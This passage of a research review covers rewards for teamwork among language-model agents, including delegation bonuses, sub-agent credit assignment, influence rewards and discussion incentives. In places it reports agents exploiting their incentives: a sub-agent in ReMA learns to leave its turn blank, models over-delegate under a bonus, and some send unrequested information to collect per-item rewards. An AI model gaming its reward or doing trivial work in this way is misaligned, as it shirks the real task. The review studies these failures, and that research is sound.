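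Running more sub-agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time either. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Kimi's bonus made it delegate too much.

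How useful a team is depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that sub-agents tend to help when a job splits into parts with few connections, while a single agent often handles tightly connected work better. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that on randomly chosen coding tasks, parallel sub-agents raised the cost severalfold but improved the final score only slightly. A single agent could get part of that gain by checking its own work or starting again with a fresh context.

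A bonus that rewards delegation on every task would therefore encourage some delegation that isn't worth the resources it uses. One remedy is to include resource use in the reward. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains its orchestrator with an objective that rewards task performance and workable plans, and penalizes the resources needed to carry out those plans. *Parason* (2026) applies a similar idea to parallel lines of reasoning within one model. It rewards parallel branches and shorter critical paths, but keeps correct answers as the main source of reward.

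### Learning to delegate without a bonus

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the final answer and changed how sub-agents learned from it. Their system makes four attempts at each question. Training normally strengthens everything the agents did in the better attempts and weakens everything they did in the worse ones. This discourages a sub-agent that found good evidence if the orchestrator misused it, and encourages one that gave a misleading report if the team answered correctly anyway.

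To prevent this, a separate language model that is given the correct answer labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The labels stop training from weakening the behaviour behind a helpful report or strengthening the behaviour behind a harmful one, but they add no reward of their own. The table shows results on BrowseComp for four versions of the same model.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question |
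|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on examples | 72.50% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 422 |
| Both, every agent gets the team's credit | 71.00% | 323 |
| Both, credit filtered by the labels | 73.49% | 244 |

Filtering the credit raised accuracy by 2.49 points over shared credit and cut critical steps by 24.5%. Compared with the starting model, accuracy rose by only one point, but critical steps fell by 39.5%. The reward had no term for speed, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator repeats fewer searches when reports are reliable, though they did not measure this directly.

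Before any of this training, the model scored 58.0% with sub-agents and 59.0% without them. Training on examples therefore accounts for most of the later improvement. Examples can solve the same problem as a bonus for starting sub-agents, because a model trained on examples of successful delegation doesn't have to discover it by chance.

The setup in the second row of the table resembles Kimi's without the bonuses. Its result was worse than the starting model's, but its model and training data differ from Kimi's. Adding Kimi's two bonuses to that setup would test them directly.

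### Lazy agents

A team can also fail when its members have to take turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier system called ReMA, in which one copy of a model plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the calculations. Both copies learn only from the final answer. After training, the second copy often left its turn blank or just summarised the plan. The pair scored 74.4 on the MATH500 test, down from 75.0 before training. Instructing the copies not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

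Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the learning algorithm, which divides each attempt's effect on training by its number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn attempt therefore has three times the weight of a turn in a correct six-turn attempt. Attempts with lazy replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the algorithm favoured them. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem.

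They therefore added an influence reward. It compares how likely the model finds a teammate's next step with and without the current step in its history:

influence = log p(next step | full history) − log p(next step | history without the current step)

If removing a step halves the probability of the teammate's reply from 0.5 to 0.25, the step's influence is log 2, or about 0.69. If removing it doesn't change the probability, the influence is 0. The program averages the influence of similar steps from other attempts so that the score depends less on exact wording. The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give influential steps the lowest scores. This is probably a misprint, or a later part of the calculation reverses it.

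The full method removes the division and adds two rewards: the influence reward and one for restarting when earlier work was misleading. The table shows accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network).

| Test | Trained single agent | ReMA | Full method | Full method without influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 13.33 |
| AMC23 | 55.00 | 50.00 | 62.50 | 52.50 |
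| Gaokao2023en | 64.60 | 57.92 | 65.20 | 63.38 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.60 | 42.58 | 52.34 | 45.31 |

The pair beat the single agent on all four tests with the influence reward, but lost on all four without it. This is the clearest evidence that a reward for teamwork can improve a language-model team's work. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40, so the influence reward accounts for two extra correct answers on the first and four on the second. The scores also don't account for the extra computation that longer exchanges need.

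The training and test problems are all in mathematics. Both roles use the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would work with a different partner. As in games, influence may also be harmful, since a confident mistake can change what a teammate does next. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead rewards each agent for its marginal contribution to the team's result.

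### Rewards for discussion

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained small language models to discuss their answers. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. A separate model, the verifier, scores each answer by how likely it is to be correct, and an agent's reward includes the scores of later answers that it may have influenced. Park and colleagues then added four incentives:

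| Change from one turn to the next | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Agent corrects its answer when the majority was right | α₁ |
| Agent corrects its answer when the majority was wrong | α₀ |
| Majority becomes right after the agent answered correctly | β₁ |
| Majority becomes right after the agent answered wrongly | β₀ |

The last incentive exists because a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning. Changing from a right answer to a wrong one loses the same amount that the opposite change gains, so if α₀ and α₁ are equal, an agent can't gain by switching back and forth.

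Setting α₁ to 2 had the clearest effect. Agents dropped a right answer shared by the majority in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. They also switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one slightly less often (21.9%, down from 22.9%), so the incentive mainly stopped agents from abandoning right answers. Park and colleagues report a 2.57% relative improvement for α₀, but the net correction rate calculated from their proportions was 6.81% without the incentive and 6.78% with it. The β incentives changed the net rates by less than 0.3 percentage points. In three-turn discussions, all four incentives together improved accuracy by an amount that Park and colleagues call "relatively modest".

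The training as a whole carried over to new tasks. Models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another scored 72.0% on mathematics problems after three turns of discussion, compared with 64.0% for untrained models. Models trained on mathematics scored 50.7% on the statement task, compared with 46.8% for untrained models. These tests don't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the rest of the training. Park and colleagues also paired different models, but only ones they had trained together.

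*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested a simpler incentive, which was to reward communication itself. Language models in a simulation could earn $1,000 for each piece of information they shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. The offer was in the models' instructions and played no part in training. Some models began sending information that nobody had requested, but the rules cancelled duplicates, so they couldn't earn the bonus twice for the same piece.

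*CollabBench* (2026) describes a teaming bonus used in training. A language model worked with a simulated partner in Overcooked and in a household game about finding and delivering objects. The model earned a reward for each message it sent. A judge model also scored how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic its behaviour was, partly to discourage frequent but empty messages.

When the researchers removed these rewards in the household game, the model still became much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. In a study with 15 people, models trained with and without the rewards both finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained model. Participants rated the model trained with the rewards higher and described the other as efficient but cold. Biswas and colleagues reported a similar result in Overcooked.

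The people were new partners for the model, though 15 is a small group. The simulated partners were a weaker test because, although the researchers kept the 15 test personalities out of training, they made the training personalities by slightly altering the behaviour of the test ones.
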